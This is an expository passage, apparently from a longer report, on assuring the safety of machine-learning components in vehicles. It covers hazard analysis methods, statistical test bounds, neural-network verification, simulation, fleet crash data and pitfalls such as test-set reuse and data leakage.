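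The method's template is a table that links each step to its failure modes, their causes and current good practice. It also has columns for guide words, the three scores, recommended actions and the person responsible. In the data preparation step, for example, the guide word "missing" leads the analyst to consider poor handling of missing values, and the suggested control is a standard cleaning procedure.

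In some of the template's other ready-made pairs, the remedy fits the failure less well. For incorrect normalisation, which means putting the inputs on the wrong numerical scale, the template's remedy is to automate the creation of new input features, which would not correct the scale. For badly designed features, the remedy is to document every transformation, which helps engineers trace the fault later but does not prevent it. A team could accept both rows unchanged and still have both faults. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work, so they do not yet have evidence that teams using the template build models with fewer faults.

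### How a list of visual hazards reached 1,470 entries

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guide words to computer vision as a whole. They chose HAZOP over FMEA because HAZOP works when analysts know little about the system at the start. In their model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or fog, meets objects and reaches a camera, which sends data to an algorithm. They divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters in total, such as the transparency of the medium, and combined each parameter with 17 guide words. Some of the 884 combinations had no meaning and others had several, which gave 947 meaningful entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year.

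The published *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has 1,470 rows, numbered 0 to 1,469, but it is more accurate to say that it lists 947 hazards. Having too few light sources takes up three rows, for faint light, too many shadows and very sharp shadows. Other rows contain only the word "MISSING" or a reference to another row. The larger figure still appears in later papers. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, give 1,470 as the number of individual hazards, citing the same study.

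By either count, the analysis is no longer lightweight. The work grows with the number of parameters times the number of guide words. Three attributes of the braking system's distance report and seven guide words make 21 combinations, which a small team could discuss in an afternoon at ten minutes each. At the same pace, 884 combinations would take 147 hours, or about four working weeks, not counting the time to compare notes and check the results.

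Testing would take far longer. A hundred photographs of each of the 947 hazards would come to 94,700, and the hazards form almost 450,000 pairs, such as fog with a dirty lens. Radlak and colleagues think a complete analysis of one machine-learning component, from its hazards to the installed software, typically takes more resources than an academic research group has. An early analysis should stop long before that point. It can reasonably stop when new rows no longer change a requirement, a limit on use or the plan for collecting data.

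A team can also start from the long list and shorten it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) keeps 954 rows on safety-related image changes and demonstrates its method on only eight such changes. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) presents a shorter list for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras and so could be used for emergency braking. Zendel and colleagues started with about 750 entries, removed the clearly irrelevant ones to leave 350, then merged or dropped others until 117 remained.

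They then searched several public data sets for an image of each of the 117 hazards. They found images of 48 and none of 50 others. The remaining 19 were apparently cases where the affected area was too small, the correct distances were unavailable or the experts disagreed. One of the missing hazards was dried mud on one of the two lenses. A carmaker that plans to use such data could add muddy-lens images to its collection plan before training a model.

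Zendel and colleagues also ran a range of stereo algorithms on the data and found that the images with listed hazards tended to be harder. This supports the list, but the analysts had instructions to prefer images that showed a hazard most strongly, so some difference was likely. Most of the algorithms were also conventional programs, and different images may be hard for trained models.

### Do different analysts find the same hazards?

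Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same braking system. They report 21 hazards from FMEA and 22 from STPA, with 13 in common and 30 in all. Their table of matches, however, pairs the 13 FMEA hazards with only 11 from STPA, because two of the STPA hazards are broad enough to match two each. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found, including three forms of needless braking, and 8 that only FMEA found, including the attacker who imitates a sensor. Either analysis alone would have missed more than a quarter of the combined list.

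Deciding which hazards match across the two methods is also a matter of judgement. The FMEA has an entry for erroneous radar and camera output, and the STPA has one for incorrect input from object detection. The table treats them as different hazards, each found by only one method, but they look like the same one. The analysts also rated their severity differently, giving 3 out of 5 in the FMEA and "catastrophic" in the STPA.

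Even combined, the two lists are probably incomplete. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many are caught both times, and the same arithmetic gives a rough figure here. Counted the STPA way, one analysis found 22 hazards, the other found 19, and 11 were in both, which makes 30 different hazards. If the two analyses were independent, the total would be about 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, so both would have missed about eight. The true number could be lower if the table leaves out some matches, or higher if both analysts tended to overlook the same hazards. The second is a real concern because neither analysis includes any human errors, although the function depends on how a driver responds to a warning.

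One person carried out each analysis, so the differences may come from the people as much as from the methods. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry and the STPA analyst had five years in research.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had more participants, with 21 students randomly assigned to three groups of seven. The students used STPA, FMEA and fault trees (which work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it) to analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA led to more distinct software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to use and understand. The number of requirements does not show how many were important, and the experiment did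 not measure whether students using the same technique found the same requirements.

Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, also studied automatic emergency braking, but evaluated the methods with a model of how readily people accept a technology. This may help a company choose a method its engineers will use, but it does not measure how many hazards they would miss. Sun and colleagues discuss combining the methods, and the partial overlap in Sulaman and colleagues' results is a good reason to do so.

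The computer-vision work gives more direct evidence that analysts disagree. Zendel and colleagues found that different people could interpret the same entry in the general list quite differently, so for the stereo list they wrote one agreed description of each hazard. They advise revising any such list after its first use to clear up misunderstandings.

Language models could make a second analysis much less work. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues built a free tool that uses them to carry out parts of an STPA (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). They tested it on real STPA models made by engineers and researchers, and report high accuracy. This is encouraging for slow work such as filling in tables and linking hazards to requirements, but it is weaker evidence that the tool finds hazards people overlook. If the tool is scored against an existing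 analysis, hazards missing from both don't lower its score. For example, a tool that reproduced all 22 of Sulaman and colleagues' STPA hazards would get a perfect score despite missing the eight that only FMEA found.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes using a language model both to carry out a hazard analysis and to validate it. The validation might catch contradictions and gaps in the tables, but the model may well miss the same things that it missed in the analysis. For now, it seems wise for people to write their own list of hazards before they see the model's.

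### What the analysis can and cannot settle

After a few sessions, the braking team would have a list of hazards and several requirements, such as the limits on delay and false braking. They could also restrict when the function is used, for example by switching it off and warning the driver when mud covers a lens. They would also know what to test early, including small cars, reflections and a driver who presses the pedal during automatic braking. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) recommends HAZOP for finding such targeted test cases.

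A hazard analysis done before the model is finished does not provide a failure rate, because measuring one requires statistical testing of a finished version. The occurrence scores in an FMEA can look like measurements. On Sulaman and colleagues' scale, which runs from 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent, their analyst puts the likelihood of a failed handover at 10 per cent. But that estimate is based on the complexity of the component, not on a count of failures.

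Analysts also cannot discover what a model will learn. They can write "the model relies on the wrong cue" in a table, but they cannot specify which cue. A model might learn to recognise cars by the dark shadow underneath them, and then miss some on overcast days. The haze tests on speed-limit signs also revealed differences between models that no one could have predicted from their designs. Analysts can still prepare for such flaws by having the test team set aside images of cars without shadows.

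A common objection is that these analyses turn into checklists. A team with a ready-made table may fill in the rows and stop thinking about problems the table leaves out. Schmitt and colleagues themselves recommend their template both as a "checklist" and as evidence that a team developed its model with "the highest level of rigor". A completed template is poor evidence of rigour, particularly when some of its remedies do not address the faults listed beside them.

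But a list also preserves experience that a new team lacks. The public data sets for stereo vision contained no example of 50 of the 117 hazards, and it took a systematic list to show this. Guide words are harder to tick off than ready-made rows, because the team has to work out what, for example, a "late" report would do to their particular car.

Teams can reduce the risk by holding their own session before opening the published list. A reviewer can then pick ten rows at random and ask what changed as a result of each one. Each row the team marked as relevant should have led to a requirement, a test, a design change or a written reason for doing nothing.

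## What does detailed checking add, and how much can it prove?

To measure how often a machine-learning component fails, engineers need to run many tests on a fixed version of it, using data the developers have never seen. Detailed checking also includes tests under difficult conditions, mathematical proofs about the trained model, and trials of the whole system. Each method supports a different kind of claim, and engineers can work out in advance many of the limits on what it can show.

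### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose the carmaker wants to claim that its stop-sign detector misses fewer than one sign in 1,000. One test is one approach to one sign, and the detector fails if it does not report the sign in time. If it fails with probability p on each approach, and the approaches are independent, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team wants a detector this bad to pass only rarely, so it sets a small limit α on that chance:

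(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05. With p = 0.001, the right-hand side is 2,994.2, so the team needs 2,995 approaches without a miss. When p is small, the number needed is close to 3/p.

| Claimed failure rate | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
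|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in a million | About 3 million | About 4.6 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.6 billion |

A car that passed a new stop sign every three minutes would need 150 hours of driving for the second row and 17 years of non-stop driving for the third.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures in the test. It does not mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. To calculate that chance, an assessor also has to say how likely the system was to be good enough before the test.

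The formula also assumes a single attempt. Suppose the detector misses a sign on approach 1,800, the developers make a fix, and the team restarts the count. If the true miss rate stays at one in 1,000 despite the fixes, each new attempt has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and ten attempts have a 40 per cent chance of at least one pass. The team should therefore report every attempt. It can also decide beforehand to allow one miss, which raises the requirement from 2,995 approaches to about 4,740.

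### Frames, roads and weather

The car's camera records about 90 frames on each approach to a sign, so after 33 approaches the team has almost 3,000 frames. If the team counted each frame as a test, it could claim a miss rate of about one in 1,000 after one afternoon.

But frames from one approach tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the team would have only 33 tests, which support a miss rate below 8.7 per cent. For cases in between, a standard approximation counts m frames with correlation ρ as about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, 90 frames count as about nine. Separate approaches can also be correlated, for example if they all take place in one town during one dry week.

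The result holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the failure probability as a sum over all inputs x:

failure probability = Σ (1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability of x in use)

The second factor is the operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 10,000 in most conditions but one in 50 on wet nights. In a region where wet nights account for 2 per cent of approaches, its overall miss rate is about 0.0005, which satisfies the claim. In a region where they account for 10 per cent, the same detector has a miss rate of about 0.0021, more than twice the limit.

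The team could easily overlook this weakness. In the first region, only about 60 of its 2,995 approaches would be on wet nights, and a detector that misses one sign in 50 would miss none in 60 approaches about 30 per cent of the time.

### The same calculation for driving

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Their best-known result, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* summarises, treats each mile as a test and a death as a failure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the US, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded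 that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Stricter targets require even more driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that a target of one fatal accident per billion hours would require 30 billion miles of driving, at an average of 30 miles an hour. A car exactly at the target rate would have one fatal accident over that distance on average, so completing it without one gives only about 63 per cent confidence that the car meets the target. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 90 billion miles without a fatal accident.

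These calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk and that the miles are independent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider this an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, for a finished version of a car in unchanging conditions. The approximation fails after a thorough retraining or a move to another country. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the stricter view that any change to the code invalidates the mileage evidence. Taken literally, this would mean that a company that updates its software monthly never has more than a month of evidence. Whether old miles still count should depend on what changed. For example, if a simple, unchanged backup system prevents most crashes, Zhao, Salako and colleagues see an argument for treating the overall crash rate as roughly constant.

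They also show how other evidence can reduce the number of miles. Suppose conventional verification of the backup system has made assessors 90 per cent sure that the car is at least a hundred times safer than the bound p. The method assumes the worst case consistent with this belief, which is that the failure rate is p/100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise only just above p. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the car is within the bound is then at least

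0.9(1 − p/100)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − p/100)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

With RAND's value of p, this reaches 95 per cent after about 69 million miles. Assessors who start out 50 per cent sure need about 273 million miles, and those who start out 10 per cent sure need 476 million. The saving depends entirely on the earlier evidence, which will probably have to come from the conventional parts of the car, because Bensalem and colleagues think failures in learned models are so easy to find that no one can presume a model is free of them.

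### What driverless fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to RAND's figure, but RAND's figure applies only if there were no deaths, and Waymo's published rates group deaths with serious injuries. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

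The evidence on more common outcomes is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Its percentages imply three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. A 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even the upper end is about 85 per cent below 58. For crashes with any reported injury, the rates per million miles are 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

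The results for single cities are less certain. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in the most serious crashes, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the study counted police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, and that Austin was the only one of four cities where the driverless cars had the higher rate. Waymo's own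 figures for Austin are well below those for human drivers, but they cover only more serious crashes and run to 2026.

Waymo's crash data is good evidence that its fleet has been safer than the average human driver on the streets it serves. The data does not cover snow, which is rare in those cities, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. The data also combines successive software releases, so it describes the fleet's history better than it describes the current version. Waymo bases its claim that a release is "safe enough" on a separate safety case, then uses the crash data to check that judgement.

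### Coverage and robustness

Most driving happens in ordinary conditions, so a team that wants to know about rare ones has to look for them deliberately. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, want verification to cover all the requirements and operating conditions of the intended use, with tests that are meaningful for that use. For a car, they consider robustness to changes in weather more meaningful than robustness to changes in image contrast.

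Coverage measures which conditions a team has tested, but even complete coverage can be weak evidence of reliability. The table of conditions in Hawkins's stop-sign example has 1,728 combinations, not all of which can occur. One successful test in each would give complete coverage, but a detector that misses half the signs in one combination would have a 50% chance of passing there. To support a miss rate below one in 1,000 in every combination separately, the team would need 2,995 approaches for each, or about 5.2 million in total.

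Some coverage measures are instead based on the model's internal activity. Programmers have long measured the share of a program's statements that their tests run, and researchers have adapted the idea by counting how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. However, a test set could activate every neuron without including any wet nights. Bensalem and colleagues also doubt that the measure is useful, because a neuron, unlike a program variable, has no clear meaning.

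Robustness testing starts with an image that the model classifies correctly, alters it, and checks whether the answer changes. The alteration may be realistic, as in the earlier test that added haze to speed-limit signs. It may also be a deliberate attack, in which software repeatedly calculates how to adjust each pixel to increase the model's error and makes a small change in that direction. This search is much more efficient than trying random changes. Any failure it finds is certain, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

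### Proving a property of a network

Formal verification tries to remove that doubt by covering every input in a stated range. Take a toy network whose only input is a change in brightness, x, from −1 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative:

a = max(0, x)  b = max(0, −x)  y = 1.5 − a − b

Here y is the network's score for "stop sign" minus its score for the best alternative. The property to prove is that y is above zero for every x from −1 to 1.

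The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the lower bound on y is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is inconclusive because it assumes a and b can both equal 1 at once, which is impossible. The verifier then splits the range in two. When x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and y is at least 0.5. When x is between −1 and 0, a is zero and y is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover the whole range, so two short calculations prove the property for infinitely many inputs. If the constant were 0.8 instead of 1.5, the verifier would find a counterexample at x = 1, where y = −0.2.

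The difficulty is the number of splits, since a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Practical verifiers use tighter bounds to rule out most of these combinations at once.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools verify neural networks. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182.

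The tools do best on small networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs describing the aircraft's state. Three tools settled all 186 verification problems set for these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. When researchers first tried these problems, some took days and others never finished. With only five inputs, one proof can cover a range of flight situations.

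The competition also shows that proof tools can find violations that testing misses. One deliberately simple entry used only pixel-nudging search to look for counterexamples. It found 38 of the 47 violations in ACAS Xu, but none on a benchmark with counterexamples designed to be hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 on that benchmark.

Networks that classify images are harder to verify. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara contributed a benchmark of 45 problems on three networks that recognise German traffic signs. To solve each problem, a tool must prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel may change by a small amount, or find a counterexample. No tool proved any of the 45. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, and nine remained unresolved. The most accurate of these networks classifies 96.45 per cent of German test signs correctly, so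 a network can have a good average score and still fail on tiny changes. Software searched for these worst cases, so the result doesn't measure how often they would occur on a road.

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, so size alone does not prevent proof. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector that takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. But each proof covers only small changes to one particular image, so even a thousand of them would not show that the network will recognise a sign in a new image.

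Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one network that classifies 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN can prove that the answer withstands pixel changes of up to 2 parts in 255. Another network of the same kind, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, classifies 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent.

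The verifiers also make mistakes. The judges counted one of the winner's results as incorrect, along with 94 from NeuralSAT, an established tool. They counted none as incorrect from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. But the judges can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On one benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to expose.

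Rounding causes further trouble. In a benchmark of 50 properties for adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and two other tools got credit for 17 counterexamples each. The 34 proofs and either tool's 17 counterexamples add up to 51, so at least one property was counted as both true and false. The likely reason is a rule that gives full points to counterexamples that violate a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a longer-term goal, that tools output proofs that separate software could check.

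Because proof takes a lot of effort, it makes sense to try easier methods first. Bensalem and colleagues describe a workflow in which engineers begin formal verification only after other searches stop finding errors.

### From the component to the car

Bensalem and colleagues recommend examining the learned component in detail and also analysing and testing the whole system, because the parts of a car can interact.

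Testing a component and its backup separately does not show how often both fail together. Suppose a map of known stop signs backs up a car's detector. The map lacks one sign in 1,000 and the detector misses one in 1,000. If these errors are independent, the car overlooks one sign in a million. But temporary signs at roadworks are often absent from maps and may also look unusual. If the detector misses one in 20 of the signs that the map lacks, the car overlooks one sign in 20,000, which is fifty times worse. Even 2,995 successful tests of the map and another 2,995 of the detector would not show which of these two rates is correct.

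The car's movements also affect the images the detector receives. When a car brakes, its nose dips and the camera points lower, which moves the sign up in the picture. Recorded images can't reproduce this unless the car that recorded them braked in the same way. The team therefore has to test with the detector controlling the brakes, on a track or in a simulator.

System tests can also show that some component errors are harmless. A detector that misses a sign at 80 metres and reports it at 75 may still leave plenty of room to stop. But a failed system test often doesn't show which component caused the failure, so engineers still need component tests.

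### What makes a simulation credible?

Simulation can supply test numbers that no road fleet could. By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, against about 20 million on roads. But a long simulated record measures the failure rate in the simulator. The rate on the road has a second part:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the car passes in simulation but would fail in reality

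Three million simulated approaches without a miss support a simulated failure rate below one in a million. To limit the chance that the car stops in simulation but not in reality, the team can drive real approaches, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the results. If 2,995 such pairs contain no such case, that chance is below one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. This limits the overall claim to about one in 1,000, however many simulated miles the team adds. To support one in a million this way, the team would need three million real approaches, which the simulation was meant to avoid.

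Simulation is therefore better for finding failures and comparing designs than for showing that a failure rate is very low. It can support a stronger claim if engineers understand why the simulator is accurate. For example, they understand the physics of braking on a surface with known grip much better than how a trained model responds to artificial rain.

In November 2026, Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a new document that gives manufacturers and regulators a common method for judging virtual test environments. It covers how well the simulation performs, how it is developed and how a team uses it. For the stop-sign detector, checking performance might involve testing whether simulated images cause the same misses as real ones. Checking development might involve confirming that developers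 test each new version of the simulator. Checking use would rule out, for example, studying braking in the rain with a tyre model built for dry roads.

Manufacturers can use the method to support their evidence for approval under UN Regulation No. 185, but they must still meet the regulation's requirements, which include combining virtual, track and real-world tests. A qualified simulator can still be wrong in conditions where nobody has compared its results with reality.

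### Which claims can the evidence support?

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests without a failure | The failure rate is below a stated bound | The tests match the conditions of use |
| Fleet record | The fleet has crashed less often than a stated benchmark | Fair comparison with the benchmark |
| Coverage | The team has tested every condition on its list | The list includes the conditions that matter |
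| Robustness testing | The model fails on the examples found | None for the failures; finding none is weak evidence of safety |
| Formal proof | A property holds for every input in a stated range | The verifier is correct and the range is relevant |
| Whole-system tests | The parts work together in the situations tested | The tested version is the one in use |
| Simulation | The simulated system behaves as claimed | Comparison with reality, before applying the claim to the road |

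None of this evidence covers everything a car could meet. Even a colour image of 30 by 30 pixels, the smallest size in the competition's traffic-sign problems, has 256²⁷⁰⁰ possible versions, a number with more than 6,500 digits. When engineers call a long test campaign "exhaustive" for a system that uses a camera on open roads, they are describing an aim. Testing or proof can be exhaustive over something definite, such as every row of a table or every brightness change between two limits, so anyone who uses the word should say what it covers.

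## How can a favourable early result hide a problem?

Suppose a company puts 1,000 machine-learning components through a quick early screen, and 200 of them have a serious defect. The screen catches 60 per cent of the defective components and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones. That means 80 defective components and 760 sound ones pass, so 9.5 per cent of the components that pass (80 / 840) are defective. The screen is useful because it roughly halves the risk, but a chance of about one in ten of a serious defect is still far too high for a component that helps control a car's brakes.

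The share of passing components that are defective depends on the starting defect rate as well as on the screen. If half of all components were defective, 30 per cent of those that passed would be too, compared with under 1 per cent if the starting rate were only 2 per cent. A team building its first component of a new kind usually doesn't know which of these starting rates is closest to its own.

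A second screen helps only if it can catch defects the first one missed. If it catches 60 per cent of the remaining 80, the share of defective components among those that pass falls to 4.2 per cent. If it uses the same photographs and misses the same defects, all 80 pass again, and the share rises slightly, to 10 per cent, because the second screen still rejects a few sound components.

Teams also rarely know how many defects their screen catches, and several mechanisms can make the true figure much lower than they think.

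### Choosing the best of many

If developers train 20 unfit models, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing a test by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes (1 − 0.95^20). The developers will choose a model that passed, and its test report will look just like a fit model's. In practice, models trained on the same data share many of their errors, so the chance that at least one passes would usually be lower than 64 per cent, but it would stay above 5 per cent unless the models all passed or failed together.

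The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on verification data. An unfit winner would pass the second test only 5 per cent of the time, which brings the overall chance of a lucky pass on both tests down to about 3 per cent. For the stop-sign detector, with its limit of one miss in 1,000, the second test requires recording another 2,995 approaches to signs. Alternatively, the team could make the first test strict enough that 20 unfit models together have at most a 5 per cent chance of a lucky pass. That takes 5,989 approaches, almost the same as the two tests combined. Unlike retesting, the stricter test works only if someone has counted every model the developers tried.

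*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many variants in private and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before it released its Llama 4 models. If all 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would make the best score about two standard errors too high on average.

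Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Some of them work for a company that competes on the site. With three variants, the gain from luck falls to about 0.85 standard errors. But a company could test nine batches of three in a row, so publishing every score matters more than the limit. The drawback for companies is that competitors would see their failed experiments.

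### Using the same test data repeatedly

Developers are also more likely to get a misleadingly good score when they reuse the same test data many times. Each score reveals a little about the data, so they can end up fitting a model to data they have never seen. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), by 2024 the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged this risk.

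Choosing a model's settings with the same data that produces its final score can inflate that score, but often by less than one might expect. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. They compared choosing settings this way with choosing them on a separate set of data. Using the same data raised the average scores by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points.

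The ranking hardly changed when every type of model had this advantage. It stayed the same on three tasks, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. When only one type had the advantage, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. The stable rankings fit earlier evidence, cited in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), that models kept much the same order on new photographs as on the heavily used ImageNet collection.

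These findings are reassuring for developers who want to know which of several models is best, but less so for safety, because a safety requirement sets a fixed threshold. An inflation of 0.08 percentage points is eight errors in 10,000, and a detector that may miss one sign in 1,000 is allowed only ten. The inflation would probably be smaller for a detector that good, since its scores would vary less, but the team couldn't tell how much smaller without fresh data.

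The harm from reusing a test set also depends on the type of task. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews reasons why reuse does less harm than theory allows, one of which is that a task with many possible answers is harder to exploit. ImageNet tests typically have 1,000 classes, whereas deciding whether a sign is a stop sign has only two possible answers.

Safety checks also tend to have several criteria, such as missed signs, false alarms and position. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) argues that the usual protection can weaken when there are many ways to be the best, although its evidence comes from deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions. Fregonara and colleagues searched at random, and they expect that a search guided by earlier scores could inflate the results more.

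### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a model benefits during a test from information it would not have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reviews from 17 scientific fields that identified leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan treat these counts as a lower bound. The counts include only known cases, so they do not show what share of all studies have leakage.

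"Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science" describes eight types of leakage. Some arise because training and test data overlap, which would happen if frames of the same road sign appeared in both. In others, an input gives away the answer. For example, one study predicted high blood pressure using data on whether patients took drugs for it. The test data can also leave out hard cases. A study of autism diagnosis excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

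Kapoor and Narayanan then examined 12 papers on predicting civil wars whose authors had shared all their code and data. Four claimed that complex machine-learning models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which let information from the test data into the training data.

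Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In three papers the advantage of the complex models disappeared, and in the fourth it fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The most impressive results were therefore the wrong ones, which is a good reason to check a model most closely when it does surprisingly well.

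They propose an information sheet with 21 questions, in which researchers argue that the training and test data are separate, that each input is legitimate, and that the test data match the claim. They report that the sheet would have caught the leakage in all four papers, though they already knew the errors when they tried it. Completing the sheet takes few resources, but it requires someone who understands both the data and machine learning. Wrong answers can give false assurance, and a reviewer can't verify the answers without the code and data.

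### A sepsis model that partly followed the doctors

Leakage can also come from the timing of information. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model to warn of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Researchers at the university's hospital measured 0.63. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent, even though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one in eight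 of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 183 cases it identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the kind of case where an alert could help most.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms, Healthcare Innovation reported. But a low threshold should also reduce missed cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The hospital's threshold of 6 was also within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

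Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases found | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

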